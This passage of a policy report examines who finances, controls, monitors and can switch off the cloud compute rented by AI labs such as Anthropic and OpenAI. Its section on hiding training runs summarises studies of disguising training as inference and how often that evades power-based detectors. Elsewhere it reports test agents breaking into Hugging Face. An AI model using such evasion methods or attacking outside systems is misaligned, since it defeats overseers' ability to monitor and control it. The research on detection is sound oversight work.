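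A single default by Anthropic could therefore trigger both Broadcom's guarantees on the chips and Google's on the buildings. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that guarantees like these may reduce the risk to each lender while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

### Notes that pay the rent

Broadcom has separately agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) traces the terms to an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026. The notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, so Anthropic can't draw the money as cash.

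The interest rate is normally 9% a year, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. According to UA.News, the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, so Anthropic could be in breach while still paying rent. If $10 billion of notes stayed outstanding for five years, the debt would grow to about $15.6 billion at 9% or $19.0 billion at 13%.

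The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions, Broadcom may convert at 85% of the market price, so $10 billion of debt would buy shares worth about $11.8 billion. The notes could therefore be most expensive when Anthropic is short of cash and needs them most. TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't expect to sell any of the notes before its IPO is complete.

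These notes let Anthropic postpone paying its rent in cash, while the October guarantee protects lenders if Anthropic defaults. The banks still need cash to recover their loans, so if Anthropic paid rent with notes for hardware that a special-purpose company had bought, Broadcom or a financing partner would presumably have to provide the cash. The note agreement allows Broadcom to bring in such a partner.

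### Chip loans at CoreWeave and other suppliers

Neoclouds also borrow against their chips. CoreWeave has often done this through subsidiaries that own the machines and collect particular customers' payments, which gives lenders a claim on both. The October deal also relies on chips and a customer's payments, but adds a guarantee from the chip maker.

CoreWeave had $14.0 billion in debt and $39.1 billion in future data-centre leases at the end of September 2025, according to *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025). It expected about $5 billion in revenue that year. Investors considered it a risky borrower, and insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $640,000 a year in November 2025, compared with $104,000 for Oracle.

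The $96 billion in that headline comes from a Financial Times count of debt at OpenAI's suppliers and backers. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion, and Blue Owl and Crusoe another $28 billion, for a total of $58 billion. Oracle, the developer Vantage and their banks were still discussing the other $38 billion. The count is a year old, and the total is probably much higher now.

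Even SpaceXAI, which mainly uses its parent's chips, may not own all of its future hardware. SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). If SpaceX rents any of that hardware to another lab, neither company will own it.

### What lenders can do, and what needs their consent

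After a default, a lender can usually demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. Under US state commercial law, a lender with a lien on the equipment can also seize and sell it, provided the sale is commercially reasonable. Second-lien lenders normally agree to let the first-lien lenders act first. If the borrower files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops lenders from seizing its property until the court allows it.

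Removing the chips from their data centre would rarely make sense. They can't generate revenue without power, cooling and a network, and a new tenant would probably want to use them where they are. Lenders would therefore usually prefer to find someone to take over the lease.

Chip loans and equipment leases also tend to restrict what the borrower or lessee may do even when payments are on time. They usually require consent to transfer the lease to another user, or to move, sell or modify the machines. Loans backed by customer payments often restrict changes to the customer's contract, because payments under that contract repay the loan. Many also treat a change in the borrower's ownership as a default.

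Restrictions on what the chips are used for are normally looser. A contract may prohibit uses that are unlawful or break export rules, but lenders have little reason to care whether a chip trains a model or answers customers. Under such terms, a pool operator could probably schedule the work on Anthropic's chips without the lenders' consent if Anthropic stayed the tenant and kept paying. Making the operator the tenant would be harder, because Broadcom's guarantee covers Anthropic's lease obligations and the lenders would want to know whether it also covered the new tenant's.

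Banks may also have a claim on the lab's own assets. Anthropic has a five-year, $15 billion credit line from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley. The Business Times reports that it included guarantees and liens. The banks must release these if two of the three main credit rating agencies rate Anthropic investment-grade. Until then, transferring Anthropic's compute contracts might need the banks' approval too.

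### What Amazon and Google get for their investment

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two largest cloud suppliers by minimum commitment, and both own large stakes in the company. The table uses Bloomberg's reading of the October S-1, which Hindustan Times republished as *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
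| Further commitment | Up to $15 billion, with conditions | $20 billion, tied to performance targets |
| Current economic stake | About 9% | At least 6.6% |
| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
| Who can waive the cap | Amazon | Google |

Amazon also holds about $6.2 billion of notes that could convert into 1.84 billion shares, or another 11% of the company. At Anthropic's planned IPO price of $70 to $78 a share, those shares would be worth $129 billion to $144 billion. Converting all the notes would take Amazon to about 20%, well above its cap. But Amazon can waive the cap, so it does little to protect Anthropic. The cap may exist mainly to keep Amazon below accounting or regulatory thresholds.

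The lack of votes is a stronger limit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares generally gain a vote only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. After the IPO, a company set up by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, will generally elect a majority of the directors.

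Amazon and Google can gain a great deal if Anthropic succeeds, but they can't use their shares to outvote its founders. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain on private investments in the first quarter of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The two companies have more influence through the conditions on future funding. Anthropic can draw on Amazon's credit facility in stages as Amazon delivers computing power, and the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares. If Amazon delivers late, Anthropic could have to wait for both the chips and some of the funding. Google ties part of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, but the targets are blacked out in the published contracts. According to UA.News, Google and AMD also link some funding to lease obligations or to equipment entering service.

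A lab that slows its growth could lose some of this money while still owing its minimum payments. Pooling Anthropic's compute could have the same effect if the operator moved capacity from customers to safety research, because Anthropic might then miss the revenue targets.

### OpenAI's suppliers as investors

Microsoft is the clearest case at OpenAI. It held about 27% of the company after the October 2025 restructuring and was also its main supplier. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from reported 2025 accounts that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs.

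In October 2025, AMD gave its customer OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at a nominal price. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The deal gives OpenAI a reason to keep installing AMD hardware but gives AMD no votes in OpenAI. If a pool operator installed other chips instead, OpenAI could miss out on some of the shares.

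Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing money as each gigawatt came into use, which would have tied its investment to the installation of its own products. A letter of intent is not normally binding, so the $100 billion was never firm funding.

### How competition authorities judged these ties

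In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained significant equity, shares of revenue, and certain consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not decide whether any partnership was unlawful or gave a cloud company control of a lab.

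The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to answer the narrower question of whether each partnership counted as a merger it could investigate. British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, followed by de facto control, where one company determines another's policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes.

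In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control, so the partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation. The CMA's conclusion is still the strongest official finding that a supplier had influence over one of these labs, and came as Microsoft was beginning to give up its exclusive rights.

In September 2024, the CMA cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's British revenue and market share were too small for the merger rules to apply. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Two months later, it found that Google had not gained such influence.

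Both decisions came before most of the current ties. Google has since invested far more in Anthropic, guaranteed data-centre leases and signed a contract worth at least $121.3 billion. The CMA could reach a different conclusion on the present facts, although Google's lack of votes would still count against a finding of control. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its cloud relationships have drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more.

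Merger tests may also miss the kind of influence that matters most for compute. Authorities look at whether a supplier can shape a lab's policy, for example through votes, board seats or dependence, but a supplier with no such influence could still own most of the chips the lab uses.

### Who depends on whom

Anthropic's suppliers could put pressure on it because they own or finance its chips, decide how quickly to deliver more, and control some of its future funding. The three big cloud companies also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 by selling Claude to their own customers. Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and says that moving its work elsewhere would be costly and slow.

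But the suppliers also have a lot to lose. Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, when Broadcom expects about $115 billion in AI chip revenue. If Broadcom let Anthropic fail, it would lose future sales, face claims under its guarantees, and perhaps hold notes worth much less than Anthropic owed. Tan's last-minute concessions to the banks are good evidence of this dependence, because he accepted more risk on Broadcom's behalf to save the deal.

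Anthropic and its suppliers currently seem to depend on each other roughly equally. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so no single financier can easily threaten it with a shortage of cash. The suppliers would gain leverage if Anthropic needed new loans or easier terms to meet its larger payments later in the decade.

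The lenders' interests are simpler, because they mainly want the rent. They might welcome a pool if a government guaranteed every payment, since the pool could then be a safer tenant than Anthropic. They would have good reason to oppose a pool that took chips away from paying customers without replacing the lost income.

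## Who can operate, inspect and switch off a rented cluster

A lab that rents chips normally decides what runs on them and can redirect its jobs at any time. The cloud company that hosts the chips can stop a training run by cutting the electricity, and the lab can't prevent this. But the company can't take the run over without the lab's code, passwords and model weights.

How much more each side can do depends on the service. A lab can rent whole machines and install its software on them ("bare metal"). It can buy a managed cloud service, in which the provider also runs some of the software between the hardware and the lab's jobs. Or it can let a cloud company sell access to its models on that company's platform, as Amazon does with Claude. The table shows the usual division of powers, though contracts can change it.

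| | Whole machines | Managed cloud service | Models on the cloud's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules the work | Lab | Lab chooses the jobs; provider's software often assigns the machines | Cloud company |
| Has administrator rights | Lab on the servers; provider on the network and management hardware | Lab inside its own virtual machines; provider on the layer below | Cloud company |
| Enters the building | Staff of the provider or the building's operator | Staff of the provider or the building's operator | Staff of the cloud company or the building's operator |
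| Holds the encryption keys | Usually the lab | Lab, often through the provider's key service | Mostly the cloud company |
| Can cut power or network access | Provider and the building's operator | Provider and the building's operator | Cloud company and the building's operator |

### An ordinary day on whole machines

The best public example of a bare-metal arrangement is the *Master Services Agreement* that OpenAI and CoreWeave signed in May 2025, which CoreWeave filed with the American securities regulator with some terms blacked out. Under it, CoreWeave supplies the machines and the staff to maintain them, while OpenAI alone is responsible for the software and data it puts on the machines.

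Normally, an OpenAI researcher would submit a job and OpenAI's software would choose the machines to run it. If a GPU failed, OpenAI would report it through a ticketing system and a CoreWeave technician would repair or replace it. CoreWeave must give at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance, or 24 hours if the work is critical. It needs OpenAI's consent to change the agreed technical specifications, and it may not access OpenAI's data unless the law requires it.

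The contract also lets OpenAI test CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses, as long as it hands over the results.

CoreWeave still controls physical access, the power and the network. Data-centre servers usually contain a small separate computer for remote management, which can restart the machine or update its low-level software. The provider normally controls that computer, even when the customer has full administrator rights over the operating system.

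When a site has several layers of ownership, more companies can interrupt the computing jobs run there. At Abilene, whoever runs the power and cooling could stop OpenAI's jobs without access to its software. The companies that house Anthropic's leased TPUs could stop Anthropic's jobs in the same way.

### Managed services and models on a cloud's platform

In a managed service, the provider's software divides its servers into virtual machines or assigns whole servers to customers. The provider's engineers maintain that software but can't necessarily read a customer's data. Amazon, for example, says its staff have no way to log in to the host machine of a Nitro server or read customer data in its memory.

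Customers of managed services often keep their encryption keys in the provider's key service. The customer decides who may use each key, but the service runs on the provider's hardware. If the provider closed the account, a lab could lose access to its data as well as its chips, unless it kept copies of the data and the keys elsewhere.

Anthropic has two arrangements with Amazon. In 2026, it reported that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Since Anthropic manages its compute as one shared resource, it probably assigns most of the Trainium capacity itself.

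Anthropic has less control over Bedrock than over the chips it rents directly. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon runs the Bedrock accounts itself and model developers can't enter them. Anthropic can still influence the service through its contract with Amazon, for example by deciding which models to supply. A pool operator that took over Anthropic's own systems would control the jobs on the chips Anthropic rents directly, but would need Amazon's help to change anything on Bedrock.

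### What a provider can see without reading the data

A provider needs some information about its customers' work to send bills and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use this information to oversee advanced AI. It proposes that cloud companies secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by limiting access. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions.

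The table summarises the information that Heim and colleagues think providers could use, based partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of chip, number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
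| Cluster data | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Job contents | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Billing records alone can put an upper limit on how much computing a customer has done. A customer who rents 16,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations, because each chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is below 10²⁶, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. Reaching that threshold would take at least 37 days, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

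Power and network data can help show what type of work the chips are doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Serving customers produces steady traffic to and from outside users. Providers already analyse some of these patterns for their own purposes. CoreWeave, for example, predicts spikes in hardware use at its data centres and adjusts the cooling, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

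Heim and colleagues cite early tests in which software told apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records from one research cluster. They warn that a 5% error rate could still be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The researchers who ran the tests had also generated most of the jobs themselves, so the jobs were probably more uniform than a cloud company's real workload.

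### Whether a lab could hide a training run

A customer could try to avoid oversight by making training look like something else. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion. Several studies have since begun to do so.

In June 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* examined the usage data that GPUs already report to software. Its dataset covers 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs without any machine learning. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training jobs as inference or as work unrelated to AI.

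In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second electrical traces while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training data. They then recorded another 680 traces using four ways of disguising training as inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) similarly checks a customer's declaration against the current its GPUs draw.

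Monitoring the power supply of a whole site would be easier than putting a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the repeating rhythm of a training run in simulated power data. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only two power readings per second.

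They also tested eight ways an operator might hide a run, and only one worked well. In its strongest form, that strategy hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the strategy also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to train a model to the same standard.

Using a full day of data also reduces false alarms. If a 1% false-alarm rate applied to each five-minute observation, a site doing nothing wrong would set off about three alarms a day. The longer test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. These results are promising, but one study measured a single GPU and the other used simulated data. The methods could do worse at real sites, which mix many jobs from different teams.

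If a site-level method did work in practice, companies other than the cloud provider could use it. The building's operator could install the meter, or an outside inspector could do so with the operator's permission. The method would therefore be useful where a lab or its parent company owns the chips and no independent cloud provider keeps records.

A lab could also divide its training among several providers. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, and classifiers become less accurate when a run is split up, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. OpenAI's move away from Azure has made this a bigger problem. Microsoft once had records of nearly all of OpenAI's computing, but now at least seven direct suppliers each have records of only a part. Seferis and Fist (2025) think a regulator could still detect a divided run if each provider could classify the work on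 its own machines, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* builds on their argument.

### Contracts and encryption limit what providers can learn

A provider may be technically able to classify a customer's work but have no right to do so. OpenAI's contract allows CoreWeave to collect operating statistics such as uptime, error rates and capacity use, as long as they aren't detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. Whether a cluster is training a new model could easily count as confidential, so CoreWeave would probably need OpenAI's permission or a legal demand to check for this.

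CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is more permissive. It lets CoreWeave monitor how Meta uses the service and use the resulting statistics for any internal business purpose, provided they don't identify Meta or include its data. This is still much less than the verification role Heim and colleagues propose, in which the provider would check what a named customer had told a regulator.

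President Biden's executive order was the main attempt to give American cloud companies part of that role. It called for them to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the rules for cloud companies.

Customers can hide more of their work with confidential computing, in which hardware encryption protects code and data while the chip is processing them, so that even the host's administrators can't read them. The chip also produces a signed report that lets the customer check what software the machine is running. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre GPUs since the H100.

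Encryption does not hide how many chips a customer has, how long the customer uses them or how much electricity they draw, so a provider would lose little of the information that the power-based methods use. Encryption also can't stop the provider from turning the chips off.

The same technology could eventually make inspection easier. Heim and colleagues suggest that a lab could use it to prove a specific fact, such as what type of data it trained on or that it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. When they wrote in 2024, a provider could verify such details only by looking directly at the customer's code and data.

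### When a provider may suspend service

CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta differ sharply on when it may cut off the customer.

| Situation | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or binding government demand | CoreWeave may suspend for as long as the order requires | CoreWeave may suspend |
| Security threat | Only at OpenAI's request | CoreWeave may suspend at its sole discretion |
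| Maintenance | Planned outages that both sides have agreed | Planned and emergency maintenance |
| Unpaid bills | CoreWeave may suspend over undisputed fees after notice and time to pay | CoreWeave may suspend for missed or late payment |
| Breach of the acceptable-use policy | No right to suspend or terminate on this ground | Counts as a breach; CoreWeave may terminate if it is material and Meta doesn't fix it |
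| After CoreWeave terminates | Service continues for a transition period, normally with payment | Meta owes the remaining fees, less what CoreWeave earns by reusing the machines |

CoreWeave blacked out the most important time limits in both contracts, including how long each customer has to fix a breach. In OpenAI's contract, it also blacked out the minimum and maximum length of the transition period. Both contracts excuse CoreWeave for interruptions caused by events outside its control. If such an event lasts 30 days, OpenAI can cancel the affected order.

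Suppose an AI agent on machines that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave began attacking another company. CoreWeave could alert OpenAI, which could stop the agent itself or ask CoreWeave to suspend the service. But under the published terms, CoreWeave could not lawfully suspend OpenAI on its own judgement and would need an order from a court or regulator. Even if OpenAI's use was unlawful, CoreWeave's only remedy under the contract would be to claim compensation for its resulting legal costs and damages. In Meta's case, CoreWeave could act immediately if the agent threatened CoreWeave's network or another supplier's systems.

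If CoreWeave cut off OpenAI without a valid reason, it could also face very large claims. The contract limits how much each side can owe the other, but not for wilful misconduct. OpenAI could try to recover lost revenue too, which the contract excludes in most other cases.

The two contracts may differ partly because the agreement with Meta covers managed software as well as hardware, which gives CoreWeave more systems of its own to protect. OpenAI probably also negotiated hard for protection against interruption. Contracts with other hosts could follow either pattern, so these two don't establish what Amazon, Google or Oracle can do to a lab.

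Standard published terms tend to favour the provider. CoreWeave can suspend access to ARENA, a service for customers evaluating its platform, "in its sole and exclusive discretion". Amazon's standard customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend an account on notice if it decides that the customer poses a security risk. A lab that commits $110 billion would probably negotiate stronger protection.

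Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could curtail its access to compute or charge more for it, according to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*. Companies include remote risks in such warnings, so this one doesn't establish that the three can suspend Anthropic's access at will. They could also limit its access without suspending it, for example by declining to sell it more capacity. From early 2027, SpaceXAI can simply end its contract with Anthropic by giving 90 days' notice.

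Cutting off a whole customer is also technically much easier than stopping one dangerous model. Heim and colleagues consider account suspension highly feasible because providers already do it. To block one model, a provider would have to know which machines were running it, and providers normally can't find that out without seeing the customer's code or data.

### What the 2026 pauses show about control

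OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work in August and September 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press.

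The labs presented these pauses as their own decisions. This is good evidence that they have day-to-day control over chips they don't own, and it fits the CoreWeave contract, under which OpenAI needs nobody's consent to stop a job. The pauses are weaker evidence about the providers' power, because a cloud company that agreed with a pause would have had no reason to switch off the cluster itself, and the labs might not have disclosed any private discussions.

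A lab can also end a pause it imposed on itself. It keeps the right to use the chips and still owes any minimum payments, so it has a financial reason to resume the paused work or use the chips to serve customers. An outside operator that wanted a lasting pause would need control of the lab's scheduling software or an agreement with every host to keep the machines off.

Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone, according to thezvi's reading of its S-1. It has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any limit on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic, not its cloud providers, would give the evaluators access to its models and internal systems.

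### What chip vendors keep after a sale

Nvidia, AMD and Google keep some technical influence over their chips after delivery, though usually less than the company hosting the chips. Each chip depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts it and manages its basic functions. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed, so neither a lab nor a cloud company can replace it with its own.

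The chips also need drivers, which let the operating system use them, and other software for running AI programs. If Nvidia stopped providing updates, the installed versions would normally keep working, but the cluster would gradually become harder to secure and might not run newer software well.

Software licences also give Nvidia a limited form of control. It sells some data-centre software by subscription, including tools for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, which work less well without a valid licence. A lab that uses whole machines and its own software does not need most of these products.

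Repairs matter more for a large cluster. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. Faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 of them. If each of those faults had required a new GPU, Meta would have replaced chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The true rate was probably lower, since some faults can be fixed without a new part. A vendor that refused to supply replacements could therefore reduce a cluster's working capacity over months or years, though a host with plenty of spare parts could delay the effect.

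A chip vendor has much more control when it also hosts the chips. Amazon designs Trainium chips and runs them in its own data centres, so Anthropic depends on it for the hardware, software, repairs and electricity. The TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom are in other companies' buildings, and Google doesn't own them. But Google still develops much of the software they need, so it may influence how well they work.

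None of this amounts to a remote off switch. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, the company said that its GPUs had no kill switches and should not have them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, and outsiders can't fully check the claim because much of the firmware is secret. But a hidden switch would be a serious security risk to those customers if anyone else discovered it.

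In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a more limited measure to catch smuggled chips. As introduced, the bill would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

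A vendor or regulator could use this to detect that a chip had left the country, but not to identify who was using it, see what it was running or turn it off. Researchers have also proposed chips that need a new digital licence at regular intervals to keep running at full speed. Whoever issued the licences could disable a cluster by refusing to renew them, without entering the building or asking the host to cut the power.

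## Pooling by agreement: consents, contract transfers and competition law

OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to put the compute they rent under one operator without a government order. One lab could buy the other or sublet its capacity to it, or both could move their contracts to a joint company. Each could also keep its own contracts and follow a common plan for using the chips. The common plan needs the fewest signatures from suppliers but is the most likely to break competition law.

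### How a compute contract changes hands

A lab can transfer a contract by assignment or by novation. Assignment passes the lab's rights to someone else, but the lab normally still has to pay if the new user doesn't. Novation replaces the lab with a new customer, so the lab owes nothing further, and all parties have to agree to it. The lab can also sublet the capacity, letting someone else use it while remaining the customer itself.

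Under American law, a customer can usually assign its rights unless the contract forbids it, and cloud contracts usually do. Amazon's standard customer agreement requires Amazon's written consent for an assignment, although Amazon can transfer the contract without the customer's consent if it sells the business. Google Cloud's standard terms have banned resale and required consent for transfers outside the customer's corporate group. They have also let either side end the contract within 30 days of learning that the other has a new controlling owner. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated their own contracts, which could be stricter or looser.

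Most of those negotiated terms are secret. The 33 exhibits that Rijo lists from Anthropic's October filing include a chip lease, a credit agreement and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but none of the large cloud contracts. So it is unknown whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft can veto a transfer. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. Reuters describes what happens if Anthropic defaults on its Broadcom leases, but not whether Anthropic may sublet the machines.

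CoreWeave's filed 2025 agreement with OpenAI names a specific company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as the customer, so the named customer would stay the same if someone bought OpenAI's parent company. CoreWeave's filed agreement with Meta includes Meta's affiliates in the customer and limits use to the customer's own business. An affiliate is usually a company under the same control. If Meta bought another lab, that lab could probably use the machines, but a joint company that Meta owned equally with a competitor might not count as an affiliate.

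CoreWeave has already transferred its side of part of a March 2025 contract with OpenAI, which CoreWeave says was worth up to $11.9 billion. A loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha shows that CoreWeave assigned one part, called Phoenix 1, to a co-borrower on the loan, presumably a CoreWeave subsidiary. The parties can therefore split such a contract and transfer a single piece. But OpenAI still had to pay for the capacity after that transfer, and a lender would worry much more about a change of customer.

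### What each route does to the contracts

The table shows the usual effects, which the wording of a particular contract could change.

| Clause | One lab buys the other | Joint company takes over the contracts | One lab sublets to the other | Common plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Usually no consent needed if the acquired lab survives as a subsidiary | Consent needed for almost every contract | Consent often needed, since many clauses also cover subletting | No consent needed |
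| Change of control | Supplier may leave or renegotiate, if the acquired lab's contract allows it | Mainly matters if the joint company's owners later change | No effect | No effect unless one lab gains control of the other |
| Limits on resale | May stop one lab from using the other's chips if the contract doesn't cover affiliates | May stop the joint company from supplying the labs | Supplier must waive them | Apply if one lab runs the other's jobs |
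| Use restrictions | Stay in force | Joint company must accept or renegotiate them | First lab stays responsible for the second lab's use | Each lab follows its own |
| Minimum commitments | Combined group owes both labs' minimums | Labs still owe them unless suppliers release them | First lab still owes them, but receives rent | Each lab owes its own, even if the plan leaves chips idle |

A takeover would disturb the fewest contracts. In Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche (2013), a Delaware court held that a takeover did not assign the target's contracts when the target survived as a subsidiary, though courts in other states could disagree. Suppliers that want a say in such takeovers therefore add change-of-control clauses.

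The price and the votes would be harder to arrange. Anthropic's IPO could value it at $2 trillion, according to Reuters, so OpenAI would probably have to pay in shares. Anthropic's directors would also have to approve a sale, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of them. The founders' company will control most shareholder votes after the IPO. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that four of the seven founders can decide any ordinary issue, so those four could block a sale if it counted as one. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so it would have a similar say if Anthropic were the buyer.

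Amazon has no comparable power as an investor. It has no votes and, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, no board seat or observer. It could object only as a supplier or lender.

A joint company would need far more cooperation from suppliers because it would start with no revenue or credit history. If Amazon agreed to a novation, its customer would no longer be Anthropic, which has large cash reserves, but a company with only what its founders gave it. Amazon would almost certainly ask Anthropic to guarantee the payments. The joint company could then decide how the chips are used, but Anthropic would still bear much of the financial risk.

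The minimums would also limit how freely the joint company could move work between providers. If it shifted so much of Anthropic's training from Amazon to Oracle that spending at Amazon fell below the minimum, someone would owe Amazon the difference, and the joint company would have to pay Oracle as well. It could avoid paying twice only if Amazon lowered the minimum or the joint company found other work for Amazon's chips.

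Subletting requires consent from fewer suppliers, since only the lab giving up capacity has to ask for permission. But that lab can't pass on more rights than it has. For example, Anthropic could sublet its SpaceXAI capacity to OpenAI only until SpaceX used its right to end the contract at short notice. Anthropic would probably also need the consent of Elon Musk, who has sued OpenAI.

Under a common plan, the labs could agree to reserve a share of their chips for joint safety tests, or appoint a coordinator to schedule their largest training runs. If each lab ran only its own jobs on its own chips, most suppliers would have no contractual reason to object. The plan would be the easiest to abandon, because each lab would keep its passwords, contracts and staff. A lab that thought it was falling behind could stop following the coordinator's instructions.

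### Rivals that already rent from each other

Competing AI companies already share a lot of hardware. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceXAI and Google, which both develop their own models. Google has also agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. Microsoft supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that this broadens Microsoft's position whichever lab does better.

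These deals are good precedents for the practical side of pooling. They show that a lab will put its code and models on a competitor's machines, that the competitor will agree by contract to let the lab control its own jobs, and that the two can agree on payment and delivery while competing for the same customers.

But they are weak precedents for joint decisions. SpaceX rents a cluster to Anthropic, but nothing in the reported terms lets SpaceX choose which models Anthropic trains on it, and Anthropic has no say in how SpaceXAI uses its remaining chips. Musk has described a right to reclaim the compute, which is unconfirmed. That right would come closest to a shared rule on use, but only SpaceX would hold it.

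Information already flows between these companies, mostly from the labs to their cloud suppliers. Anthropic warns that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models, Hindustan Times reports. A cloud company that supplies both labs can also work out how fast each is growing. The supplier may need that information to do its job, but passing one lab's plans to the other would be much riskier under competition law.

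### Whose signatures a merger of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would need

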